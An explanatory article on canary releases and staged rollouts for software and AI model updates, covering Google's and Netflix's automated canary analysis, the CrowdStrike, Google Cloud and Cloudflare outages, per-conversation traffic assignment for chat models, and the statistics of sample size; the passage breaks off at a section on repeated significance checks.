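# Canary releases and percentage rollouts for AI model updates

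## What a canary release is

In a canary release, an operator gives a new version of a piece of software to a small share of machines or users, compares that share with the rest for a limited time, and then either extends the release or withdraws it. Operators of large online services do this routinely. Tesla releases its driving software to employees and selected owners before other customers, and some AI developers release new versions of their models in stages. Engineers developed the technique to catch faults that show up in technical measurements, such as crashes and error messages. Most of the difficulty in staging AI models arises because a model can also do harm with a fluent, prompt answer that no technical measurement registers as a fault.

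The name comes from coal mining. The physiologist John Scott Haldane recommended small animals as detectors of carbon monoxide because their faster breathing and circulation make them succumb before people do. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) dates his proposal to 1913, while Lehigh University's *Birds in Science* says canaries were used in mines from 1896 until electronic sensors replaced them in the 1980s. Unlike the birds, the users in a software canary are no more sensitive to faults than anyone else. They only receive the change first, and because there are few of them, a rare fault is harder to detect among them than it would be in the whole population.

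### Canary, control and percentage rollout

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (a manual on keeping large online services running), defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest, still on the old version, is the control. Davidovič and Beyer write that Google's automated system for comparing the two checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control and does not try to establish absolute health. Two equally bad versions would therefore pass, which is one reason the *Workbook* chapter tells engineers to check fixed reliability targets as well.

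To run a canary release, an organisation needs a way to deploy a change to a subset of the service, an evaluation process that judges whether the change is good or bad, and a way for that judgement to affect the release. The last is easy to neglect. If a team sends a new version to 5% of its users and looks at some graphs, but then releases it on schedule whatever the graphs show, the process is more of a small early launch than a canary release.

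Google argues for exposing real users to software that has already passed its tests because test environments never match the live service exactly and tests rarely cover every scenario, so some defects will get through. The company also reports that new program versions and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents. Google's *Testing for Reliability* says a canary test "isn't really a test" but "structured user acceptance". The users in the canary do part of the testing by exposing the code to unpredictable live traffic, though some new faults will still be missed.

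A canary is usually the first stage of a longer rollout. In a percentage rollout, the operator raises the share of traffic or users on the new version in steps, checking it at each step. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a typical sequence in which engineers install new server software on a few machines in one data centre and watch it for a defined period, then install it on every machine in that data centre and watch again, then install it worldwide. For an Android app, the developer offers the update to a fraction of the phones and raises the fraction until it reaches 100%. If the new version fails a check, Google's tools automatically perform a rollback, returning the affected machines to the previous version. The minimum time a version must run at one stage before moving to the next is called the bake time, after the engineers' phrase "baking the binary". The right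 size and length of each stage depend on the service and the change.

### A release that fails one request in five

The *Workbook* chapter explains the benefit with a small web service that returns simple data such as the price of a product. The engineers deliberately set the new version to fail 20% of the requests it receives. If they release it to everybody, one request in five fails until somebody repairs the fault. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, the damage is

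0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

so the release adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. The added errors are always the new version's failure rate multiplied by its share of traffic, which is why a smaller canary costs less.

The same multiplication makes the fault hard to detect. Across the whole service, about 1% of requests fail, and Google notes that engineers may be unable to tell this from the ordinary background of errors. The fault becomes obvious once they count errors separately for each version, because 20% of requests fail on the canary and very few on the control. So the operator has to record which version answered each request. Google also advises using measurement intervals no longer than the canary itself. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and engineers judge it by errors over the past hour, an unrelated problem shortly before the canary began will count against the new version.

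Whether 1% is a lot depends on what the operator has promised. A service level objective (SLO) is a service's reliability target, for example answering 99.9% of requests without error. The error budget is 100% minus the SLO. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service with a 99.9% SLO and 3 million requests over four weeks. Its budget is 3,000 errors, so a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it. Google argues against a 100% target, partly because change is the leading cause of outages, and a team that could tolerate no errors could never update anything.

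Together, the two Google examples show what the canary saves, assuming that the 3 million requests arrive at an even rate and the old version makes no errors.

| | Faulty version goes to everyone | Faulty version goes to 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests in the first half hour | about 446 | about 22 |
| Share of the four-week budget spent by then | about 15% | about 0.7% |
| Time until the whole budget is gone | about 3.4 hours | about 67 hours |

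A worse fault uses up the error budget even faster. In Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, one hour of total outage consumes 140% of a 30-day budget. Under the policy in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, a team that has used up its budget may release only urgent security and bug fixes until the service regains some of its budget or the period ends. Developers who want to keep releasing therefore have their own reason to accept the delay of a canary.

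Google admits that this model is crude. It assumes that load is uniform and that the team can use the entire budget to try out new releases. A more important limit, stated in a footnote, is that the analysis covers availability but not incidents such as data leaks. The model deducts one unit of the budget for each failed request, but nothing for a request that succeeds and returns another customer's records.

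### Neighbouring techniques

Blue/green deployment uses two complete copies of a system. One serves users while the other holds the new version, and the operator then switches all the traffic to the new version at once. Rollback is easy because the operator only has to reverse the switch, but the system needs twice the resources. Since all users move together, engineers can compare the new version only with the old version's past performance. If they instead split the traffic between the two copies and shift it gradually, they are doing a canary release with a blue/green setup.

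Shadow traffic consists of copies of real requests that the operator sends to a new version without showing users its answers. Google calls this traffic teeing. It lets engineers compare the two versions' answers to realistic requests without putting users at risk. It works less well when the versions share stored data. For example, if both use the same cache (a store of recent results), the duplicate requests will make the new version look faster than it is. Because users never see the new answers, shadow traffic also gives no evidence of how they would react to them.

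A feature flag is a switch that turns a behaviour on for chosen users without installing new software, because the code is already on the server or phone. Google describes flag systems that let engineers try many changes in parallel, widen each one to a limited group of users, usually between 1% and 10%, and revert any of them separately. A flag becomes part of a canary release when somebody compares the users who have the feature with those who do not, and acts on the result.

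A canary release is hard to distinguish from an A/B test, in which a company shows two variants to two groups and compares the results. Google calls canarying effectively an A/B testing process, but the two have different purposes. According to the article *Canary Release* (2014), A/B tests are for testing a hypothesis, such as that a new layout increases sales, while canaries are for detecting regressions, things that worked before and now work worse. An A/B test may need days to collect enough data, whereas operators want a canary finished in minutes or hours. The article advises against using one experiment for both, since the two can interfere with each other.

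### Model updates and semantic harm

In an AI service, a canary release delivers a model update, meaning any change to the weights, system prompt, routing, sampling or serving software that alters what users get from an AI model. The weights are the numbers that training produces. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the developer places before the user's text. Routing decides which model answers a request, and sampling picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. The definition is broad because users cannot tell which of these changed. Editing one sentence in a system prompt can change millions of answers while the model's name and weights stay the same.

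Semantic harm comes from what a well-formed output says or does, while error codes, crashes and response times stay normal. The usual measures of failure miss this kind of harm. For example, *Implementing SLOs* has a worked example that counts a request as failed if the server returns an error code in the 500 range, and as successful otherwise. A chatbot response that tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine would therefore count as a success.

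AI services can fail without returning an error. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the severe incidents sampled for detailed study, the service returned a bad result without an error. Most of these (10.7% of the sample) involved poor-quality content. In the other 3.8%, a content filter malfunctioned and either let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. Users often reported such cases before any monitor did. Across the wider collection of generative-AI incidents of every kind, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3%, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services.

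Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so part of the gap probably reflects immaturity. The 14.5% also includes gibberish, which is more often a nuisance than a danger. On the other hand, the records may miss persuasive wrong answers, because an incident is recorded only if somebody or something notices it. The study does not measure semantic harm directly, but it supports the modest claim that a real share of serious failures in AI services produces no technical error.

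### What the method takes for granted

The faulty web service is an easy case because it meets all five assumptions that a canary release relies on. Engineers can count its failures, the failures appear quickly, the comparison links them to the change, they affect only the canary, and a rollback undoes them.

Errors are easy to count when a server returns an error code, but incorrect outputs are harder to count. Google suggests either feeding in data whose correct output is already known or calculating the correct output by a separate method and comparing the two. It notes that the second approach assumes such a method is possible and practical, which may be true for a price lookup. There is no list of correct answers for advice about a failing marriage, and two sensible people may disagree about whether an answer did harm.

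Operators need results quickly, which affects what they monitor. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* advises users of the company's experimentation product to concentrate on signals that are both severe and fast-moving, such as crash rates. This is good advice for catching crashes, but some faults take longer to appear, even in conventional software. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour would probably miss them. A two-day rollout would not detect a harm that develops over weeks of conversation.

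A control is used to check whether the change caused a fault. Without one, a team that releases on Monday may end up comparing a working day with a weekend. Even with a control running at the same time, the cause can still be unclear, because the canary and control may run on different machines or depend on the same database. Google warns that a canary with bad results is not necessarily at fault. AI outputs make the diagnosis harder. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, misconfiguration, code defects and misuse among the possible causes of an unexpected output.

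Containment fails when a request has lasting effects. *Testing for Reliability* classifies faults by order. A first-order fault harms the user whose request runs the broken code. In a second-order fault, the request damages data that a later user's request may read, and in a third-order fault the damaged data also happens to be a valid identifier from an earlier request. Most bugs are first-order. With the others, the affected user may well be in the control group, which makes that group look worse and the canary look better by comparison. Dividing the traffic also can't contain harm to people in neither group, such as a third party injured when a user acts on a model's answer.

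The last assumption, that a rollback undoes the failure, supports Google's rule of rolling back first and diagnosing afterwards when something unexpected happens during a rollout. Rolling back almost completely fixes a failed price lookup, because the user can try again and get the price. But it only restores the earlier software, and does nothing about leaked data or a decision somebody has already made. Rollback can also be slow when the software runs on users' own devices. *Canary Release* notes that the developer has less control over when each of these devices changes version.

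## Choosing which changes are staged, who gets them first and for how long

A canary release can catch faults only in the changes that pass through it. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released new program code in stages, but they let some data files and configuration (settings that alter how installed code behaves) reach every machine at once. Between July 2024 and November 2025, each had a major outage that began with a file or setting that skipped the stages.

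### Configuration and data that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. It released new versions of the program on each computer, called the sensor, to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everybody else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent detection rules to the sensors separately, as data files, so that it could respond quickly to new threats. These files went through an automatic check but skipped the stages.

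On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a template that listed 21 inputs for one type of rule when the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm for months because every earlier rule, including the ones CrowdStrike used for testing, accepted any value for input 21, so the sensor never needed to read it. The new file contained the first rule that required a particular value for that input. When the sensor looked for the missing input, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed the operating system. The automatic check had passed the file because it also assumed 21 inputs.

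CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had put more than 8 million Windows systems into a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet received the file. Ten days later, about 99% of sensors were back online. Staying a version behind did not necessarily help customers, because the file affected every sensor version from February 2024 onwards. CrowdStrike has since corrected the miscount and added checks. It also now sends rule files to a canary and then to larger and larger groups, with bake time after each step, and lets customers decide when and where to receive them.

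Google's outage of 12 June 2025 involved code that had passed through every stage of its rollout. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to it and released the code region by region. According to Google's full incident report, reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, the faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. A change of this kind on 12 June contained blank fields by mistake. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the new code, which could not handle blanks, crashed repeatedly in all of them.

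Google (2025) reports that the incident lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products, including an interface to its Gemini AI models, as well as Gmail, Docs and Meet. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and used a built-in off switch to finish disabling the faulty check within 40. Recovery took longest in one large region, where the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

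The staged rollout in May could not test code that no request had reached. Google says a feature flag would have caught the problem, because engineers would have turned the check on for internal projects first. But the flag would have caught it only if the blank policy had arrived while the check was still limited to those projects. If engineers had turned it on everywhere by early June, the same policy would have caused the same outage. Google's other main remedy, copying policy data to regions gradually even when the business wants it everywhere at once, doesn't depend on that timing.

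Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model's list of inputs, called features, comes from a file that Cloudflare generates every five minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions in a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it over the software's limit of 200, and the programs that carry customers' traffic crashed.

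The engineers were rolling out the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Each time the query ran, it produced a bad file if it reached an updated part of the database and a good one otherwise. The network therefore failed and recovered every few minutes, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Staging the database change did little to protect users because the resulting file still went everywhere at once.

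Errors began at 11:28 UTC. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, when Cloudflare sent out an earlier version of the file, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Cloudflare (2026) later put the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, which does not match this timeline. For customers on an older version of the traffic software, every request received a bot score of zero but no errors appeared, so websites that had chosen to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A canary that only counted error codes would not have detected the problem on that older software.

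Cloudflare decided to stage configuration changes the way it staged code, but had another outage before it finished the work. On 5 December, engineers were gradually releasing a security improvement when they found that an internal testing tool did not support it. They turned the tool off through a system that changes the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, and that the outage affected customers accounting for 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. The engineers were following a standard procedure for switching off a misbehaving rule, but had never applied it to a rule of this type. Switching something off is also a change, and the switches used in emergencies need to be tested beforehand.

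By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if the network's condition worsens. The company says Snapstone now covers most of its internal configuration changes. The safety work itself carried some risk. A change that Cloudflare (2026) says was meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer automated one caused an outage on 20 February 2026.

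CrowdStrike and Cloudflare kept a fast route so they could keep up with attackers, and Google kept one so that quotas would be consistent across the world. But the faults appeared quickly too. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed at the next relevant notification from Windows, Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, and an automated test at Cloudflare detected the November fault three minutes after the first errors. Sending each change to 1% of machines for ten minutes would probably have exposed all of these faults, and a ten-minute delay seems acceptable even for an urgent security rule. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes a policy of sending all code and configuration updates for Azure, its cloud service, through defined stages.

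At an AI developer, system prompts and content filter settings are the obvious candidates for the fast route, because engineers can edit them without changing the model's weights.

### Who receives a change first

Operators divide their releases in different ways. Microsoft uses "rings" for its online services, beginning with Ring 0. Its *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* gives the order in which regions receive updates to one Azure service. Amazon Web Services' *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends "waves" of increasing size and also mentions "one-box" deployments, which put a change on a single machine.

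| Service | First recipients | Later recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Google servers | A few machines in one data centre | The rest of that data centre, then all the others |
| Microsoft online services | The team that develops the service | Rings containing larger and larger shares of the service |
| Azure API Management | Two canary regions used by Azure engineers and invited customers | A pilot region (West Central US), then other regions |
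| AWS | A wave that handles few requests | Larger waves |
| Cloudflare software | Cloudflare employees | Free users, then increasing percentages of other customers |

There is no standard percentage for a stage. Microsoft lets each service decide the size and membership of its rings, and the 5% canary in Google's manual is only an example. The time spent at each stage, called the bake time, also varies. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises measuring it in hours and days rather than minutes, so that people in different regions, and people who do different tasks, have time to use the service normally. For its online services, Microsoft counts periods of high load, such as workdays. For many products this is better than counting hours, because a 24-hour bake that starts on Saturday morning includes no workday.

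Employees are a convenient first group because they can report faults directly to the people who wrote the code, and Tesla also starts with them. But people who know how a product should work tend to use it in the expected way. Microsoft says it makes Azure's canary regions more realistic by having their patterns of use resemble those of its public regions, and that engineers also run stress tests and practise recovering from failures there. These drills may occasionally take down the services of customers invited to use the canary regions.

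Cloudflare sets its rollout order partly by how much harm a failure would do, updating its least critical groups sooner and more often than its most critical ones. Free users therefore encounter more of the faults. Testing on them first may also miss some faults that matter to other customers. The outage of 5 December affected only customers who were on the older traffic software and used a particular set of security rules. If an early group had included no such customers, that stage would have ended without an error.

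The physical layout of a service also affects the order of a rollout. An Availability Zone is a part of an Amazon cloud region that is meant to fail independently of the others. According to AWS's *Implement change*, one of the company's most important deployment rules is to avoid changing several zones in a region at the same time. Customers often run copies of their systems in two zones so that one can take over if the other fails. A faulty update that reached only 2% of Amazon's machines could still take such a customer offline if those machines ran both copies.

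An early group that is good for finding faults may still be a poor basis for comparing versions. People who volunteer for new software probably use it more than people who wait, and complain about different things. If the new version does worse among volunteers than the old version does among everyone else, the difference may come from the volunteers. An operator can avoid this problem by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of the early group and comparing the two halves.

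### How large the canary should be and how long it should run

The safest canary is too small to be very informative. Suppose the old version of a service succeeds on a fraction *a* of requests, the reliability target is *s*, and the canary receives a share *f* of the traffic. If the canary fails completely, the service as a whole succeeds on

(1 − *f*) × *a*

of its requests. This stays at or above the target as long as *f* is no more than 1 − *s*/*a*, which is roughly *a* − *s* when both are close to 1. Google notes that a canary of about this size can run without interruption, because even total failure would not break the target.

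If the old version succeeds 99.95% of the time and the target is 99.9%, the permitted share is about 0.05%. On the service with 3 million requests in four weeks, the canary would receive about 1,500 of them, or 54 a day. A complete failure would show up within hours. A fault that affected one request in a thousand would probably appear only once or twice in the four weeks, and nobody could tell it from an ordinary error.

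The operator can collect more evidence by enlarging the canary or running it for longer. If traffic is steady, 10% for one hour and 5% for two hours expose the same number of requests to the new version. But the longer canary is more likely to catch a slow memory leak or a task that runs on the hour, while the larger one puts more load on any new component that all the canary's requests share. If either canary runs only in the morning, it provides little evidence about how the new version will perform in the evening.

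Google also points out that a service with many functions needs more canary traffic than one that answers a single kind of simple request, because a few dozen requests might not touch the function that changed. A general-purpose chat model is an extreme case. An update might make its answers worse only in Welsh, or only on questions about tax, and a canary that seems large could contain very few requests of either kind.

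The choice of measurements also affects how long a canary should run. Engineers can tell quickly whether requests succeed, but the number of requests waiting in a queue may need more time or a larger canary to give a clear signal. Google suggests ranking measurements by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and using perhaps no more than a dozen. Its engineers would leave out processor use for their example service because it can rise without harming anybody. If a measurement causes too many false alarms, operators start to ignore the canary or turn it off.

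These demands conflict, so Google changes the measurements from stage to stage. When engineers know nothing about a release, they keep the canary small and look for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. If the release passes, they enlarge the canary and use measurements that need more data. Past canaries can help them set the sizes more accurately than worst-case assumptions would. This approach is sensible for slow responses and long queues but less suited to semantic harm. If harmful answers are rare and take time to identify, checking for them becomes useful only in later stages, after many more people have received the new model.

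How often a team releases limits how long each canary can run. A team that releases every day can't run each canary for a week unless it runs several at once, which Google strongly advises against because the canaries can affect one another's results and engineers lose track of what is running where. Cloudflare, however, released its Workers software, which runs customers' programs, more than 50 times in one week of April 2026, and successive releases often spread through its network in parallel. This gets fixes out quickly, but when something goes wrong, engineers have more than one recent change to suspect.

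Google warns against judging an update by comparing results before and after its release, because time is one of the largest causes of change in any measurement. Suppose a service fails 0.2% of requests on weekends and 0.5% on weekdays, when it is busier. A harmless update released on Monday morning would appear to have more than doubled the failure rate. An update released on Saturday could double the weekend rate to 0.4% and still look like an improvement on Friday. Comparing the update with a control running at the same time avoids both mistakes.

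Before/after comparisons can also mislead engineers during an incident. During the first part of Cloudflare's November outage, any action taken just before a good file went out would have appeared to work. Google acknowledges that a before/after comparison may detect a serious fault sooner than a small canary, because the fault affects every user and the errors are easy to see. But every user stays exposed until the operator has returned them all to the old version.

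### Assigning requests, conversations, users or organisations

An operator splitting traffic between two versions can assign each request separately or keep all requests from one conversation, user or organisation on the same version. Assigning each request at random works well for a simple price lookup, because no request depends on an earlier one and the canary and control receive very similar traffic.

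A chat model's answers depend on earlier ones, because the service normally sends the model the previous part of the conversation with each new message. For example, a canary might wrongly tell a user that two medicines are safe to take together. If the user then asks how much of each to take, and that request goes to the control, the old model receives the false reassurance as part of the conversation and may well suggest doses. Anyone comparing the two versions would then count a harmful answer against the old one. Google describes the same kind of contamination in ordinary services, where the canary's response can change a client's next request, which may go to the control and alter its behaviour.

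Contamination spreads quickly if an operator assigns each message at random. When the canary's share is *p*, the probability that it wrote at least one of the previous *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each message is assigned separately and 5% go to the canary, about 37% of the control's tenth answers would follow at least one answer from the canary, rising to 62% for the twentieth. The chance that the canary writes all of the first ten answers in a conversation is about one in ten trillion. Because both groups would consist largely of conversations written by both models, the comparison would tend to understate any difference between them. It would be particularly poor at detecting a model that drifts into agreeing with a user's false beliefs over many messages.

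Randomly assigning each message to a model also undermines the reason for having a small canary. If the new model handles 5% of the traffic, 92% of users who send 50 messages would receive at least one reply from it.

The simplest fix is to keep each conversation on the version that started it. Google gives similar advice for systems that process long jobs in several steps, such as video encoding. It recommends that the same pool of machines, either canary or control, handle a job from start to finish, and that the canary last at least as long as one job. But people may return to a conversation after a week, so a chat service needs a rule for conversations that began before the canary. It could leave them on the old version until they end, or move them to the new version and analyse them separately.

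Some chat services save notes about a user and give them to the model in later conversations. Users of such a service need to stay on one version for the whole comparison, not just for each conversation. Otherwise, if the canary saves a note that the user can safely combine the two medicines, the old model may get that note in a new conversation the following week.

An operator can keep users on the new version as the rollout grows by giving each account a fixed number from 0 to 99, calculated from its identifier. At 5%, accounts numbered 0 to 4 get the new version. At 10%, accounts numbered 5 to 9 join them, and nobody moves back. If the operator instead drew a new random 10% of users, nine in ten of the original canary users would return to the old version, bringing notes written by the new version with them. A rollback also returns users to the old version with these notes, so the operator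 should leave those users out of the next canary, or at least record who they are.

Workplace products may need a still larger unit, the whole organisation. Colleagues share documents and projects, and one employee's model may summarise a report that another employee's model wrote. Putting everyone in the organisation on the same version keeps canary and control outputs from mixing in this way, and spares colleagues differences in behaviour between versions. Cloudflare goes further with its Workers software, running separate copies of the service for different groups of customers so that a crash in one copy should not spread to the others.

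The disadvantage is that there are few organisations and they vary widely in size. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, and the ten largest account for half of its traffic. If it picks 5% of the customers at random, there is about a 60% chance that the canary will include none of those ten. The canary will then carry only about 2.5% of the traffic. If it does include one of them, that customer's usage may dominate the results. Ten thousand employees who use the model for the same task also provide less evidence than ten thousand unrelated people, so the comparison needs more users. The developer can reduce the imbalance by grouping customers by size and type and drawing at random from each group, but there will still be only ten large customers to draw from.

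## Comparing the canary with the control and rolling back automatically

Once a canary and a control are both serving users, the team has to decide whether the difference between them justifies stopping the release. A team with one release a week can do this by comparing graphs by hand. Google and Netflix built systems that make the comparison automatically. Google evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to its live services every day, far too many for people to inspect.

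### Google's Canary Analysis Service

Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) evaluates releases but does not change them. A separate program, the rollout tool, installs the new version on part of a service, then sends CAS lists of the running copies in the canary and in the control, along with the period to compare. CAS runs a set of checks, each of which takes one measurement, such as the crash rate, and applies a statistical test to its values in the two groups. If any check fails, the verdict is FAIL, and the rollout tool can roll back or alert an engineer. Otherwise, the verdict is PASS, and the tool continues the release. According to Davidovič and Beyer, CAS needs at least five minutes of data and gives its verdict within a few minutes after the period ends.

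CAS checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, so its usefulness depends on choosing the right things to compare. A change to a service's front end may overload a back end. Engineers can therefore request two comparisons, one between the new and old front ends and one between the back ends that receive traffic from each.

CAS returns NONE if it can't reach a verdict because a system it relies on is unavailable. An operator has to decide in advance what the rollout tool should do in that case. Holding the release at its current stage seems the best choice, because a faulty version that also breaks the monitoring would otherwise escape the check.

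Google's developers chose not to attach a confidence score to CAS's verdict, because each rollout tool would then need its own rule for acting on the score. They also didn't want to require every engineer to understand statistics. If an engineer doesn't choose a test, CAS may run dozens and compare the results with those from similar past releases. It ignores a failed check if that check usually fails for the program. For example, if a measurement often differs by more than 1% between two healthy versions, CAS soon stops counting differences of that size as failures.

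This learning reduces false alarms, but if a team keeps retrying a dangerous release, CAS eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal. CAS is most lenient with programs that have no history, although their engineers probably know least about how they will behave. It can also warn about acceptable changes. If a new version takes twice as long to answer but gives much better answers, CAS will flag the delay in one region after another, and the engineers have to deal with each warning.

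Davidovič and Beyer say that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may differ in other ways, such as having older software or fewer engineers. The CAS team considered ignoring a random selection of failed verdicts to see how much damage followed, but concluded that outages vary too much for the experiment to give a clear answer. The team mostly studied past outages that CAS could have caught but did not. These studies helped it decide what to build next, but they are weaker evidence of how much CAS prevents.

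### Kayenta

Kayenta is the canary analysis tool in Spinnaker, an open-source software release system that Netflix and Google built. In the talk *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms*, published by LaunchDarkly, engineers from the two companies say Kayenta evolved from a system that Netflix had used internally for years. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, Netflix expected the tool to make thousands of judgements a day by the end of its release year.

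Kayenta collects the same measurements from the canary and the control, as Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains. A component called the judge then removes extreme values and compares the two sets. It labels each measurement Pass if it finds no significant difference, High or Low if the canary's values are significantly higher or lower, and Nodata if there are too few values to compare.

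The judge uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values from both groups together and checks whether those from one group tend to rank higher. Since only the order matters, one extremely slow minute counts for little more than a moderately slow one. This makes the test robust to outliers, but it may miss a fault that makes a few requests extremely slow and leaves the rest unaffected.

Kayenta combines the labels into a score from 0 to 100. Engineers sort the measurements into groups. Each group's score is the percentage of its measurements that pass, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary, which Kayenta scores once an hour, and two thresholds. The canary fails immediately if any hourly score is below 75, and its final score must be at least 95. A canary that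 scores 80 after the first hour can therefore continue, but it fails if its score is still 80 at the end.

An average can hide a serious fault. A canary with one group of 20 measurements scores 95 and passes when 19 of them pass, even if the failed measurement is the error rate. Engineers can prevent this by marking a measurement as critical. If a critical measurement is High or Low, Kayenta sets the score to 0 and the canary fails immediately. CAS in effect treats every check as critical, except those it has learned to disregard.

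Spinnaker's developers advise collecting at least 50 values of each measurement for every judgement. To meet this minimum for an hourly judgement, the monitoring system must record a value at least every 72 seconds. Each value is usually a summary, such as the average response time over a minute, so 50 values could represent 50 requests or 50 million.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. *Canary analysis*, an article by Davidovich and Chamley promoting Kayenta, reports this estimate without explaining how Waze arrived at it. At the time, Waze was still testing its Kayenta process and required an operator to confirm each result before the release went ahead.

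Davidovich and Chamley recommend testing the analysis on versions whose quality is known. Engineers can give it a deliberately broken version, which it should reject. They can also run an A/A test, in which the canary and control are identical and the canary should pass. A single A/A test is weak evidence, because even a badly tuned analysis will sometimes pass it. Repeating the test a few hundred times gives a useful estimate of how often the analysis will stop a harmless release.

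### Why the control should be newly started

Comparing the canary with the machines already serving everyone else can be misleading, because those machines may have been running for weeks while the canary has only just started. A new server starts with an empty cache, so a harmless update can appear to slow the service down.

The difference in age can also hide a fault. If the new version leaks memory, it may still use less in its first hour than an old server that has been filling its memory for a month, and the engineers will conclude that the new version is more efficient.

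Spinnaker's developers recommend starting fresh copies of the old version at the same time as the canary. This control, which they call a baseline, should have the same number of machines as the canary and receive the same amount and type of traffic. The canary and baseline then both start with empty caches, and the version is the only planned difference between them. The existing machines continue to serve everybody else, but engineers leave them out of the comparison.

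However, a small fresh control provides less data than the rest of the service. A team that needs the extra data can compare the canary with all the older machines instead. In that case, it makes more sense to watch for crashes from the start, since they are quite likely in the first minutes, and to begin comparing response times once the canary's caches have filled.

### How many requests a comparison needs

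Random variation means that two identical versions will rarely have exactly the same error rate. Before starting a canary, engineers can calculate how many requests they need to distinguish a real rise in errors from chance. If the old version fails on a proportion *p*₁ of requests and they want to detect a rise to *p*₂, the standard formula for the number of requests in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

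The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of raising an alarm when the versions are equally good. For a 5% level in a test that looks for a difference in either direction, it is 1.96. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and for 80% power it is 0.84. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%, the engineers need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.011856) / 0.002² ≈ 43,000

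requests in each group. The divisor is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests. The table applies the formula to a service that has 3 million requests in four weeks and normally fails 1% of them. The canary and the fresh control each receive 5% of the traffic.

| Rise in the error rate | Requests needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
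| 1% to 5% | about 280 | about 75 minutes |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 | about 10 hours |
| 1% to 1.2% | about 43,000 | about 8 days |
| 1% to 1.1% | about 163,000 | about 30 days |

A canary lasting a few hours would catch a doubling of errors on a large service but not on this one. If the team stopped after 1,000 requests in each group, it would detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.2% only about 6% of the time. The canary would nearly always pass, so "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the error rate hadn't risen.

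The team could shorten the test from eight days to four and a half by comparing the canary with all the rest of the traffic, because the canary would then need about 24,000 requests instead of 43,000. But this would compare the canary with older machines. If the team split the traffic equally between the versions, the test would take less than a day, but half the users would be exposed to the new version.

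Even with enough requests, a test with 80% power misses one in five faults of the chosen size. This gives a team an incentive to retry a failed release unchanged, because a faulty version has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A team should have to find the cause of a failure, or at least look for it, before trying again.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, so operators need more requests than it gives if each user sends many similar ones. Rarer events also require far more requests, which is a particular problem when comparing how often two chat models give harmful answers.

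The hardest part is often choosing *p*₂, since nobody knows in advance how bad a fault will be. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that engineers who plan for too small a difference need a very long test, while those who plan for too large a difference will probably miss the fault. A more immediate problem is that no sensible engineer will wait for all 43,000 requests if the canary is failing badly after 500.

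### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A conventional significance test controls the rate of false alarms only if engineers use it once, at a time they chose beforehand. If they check repeatedly and stop the release at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

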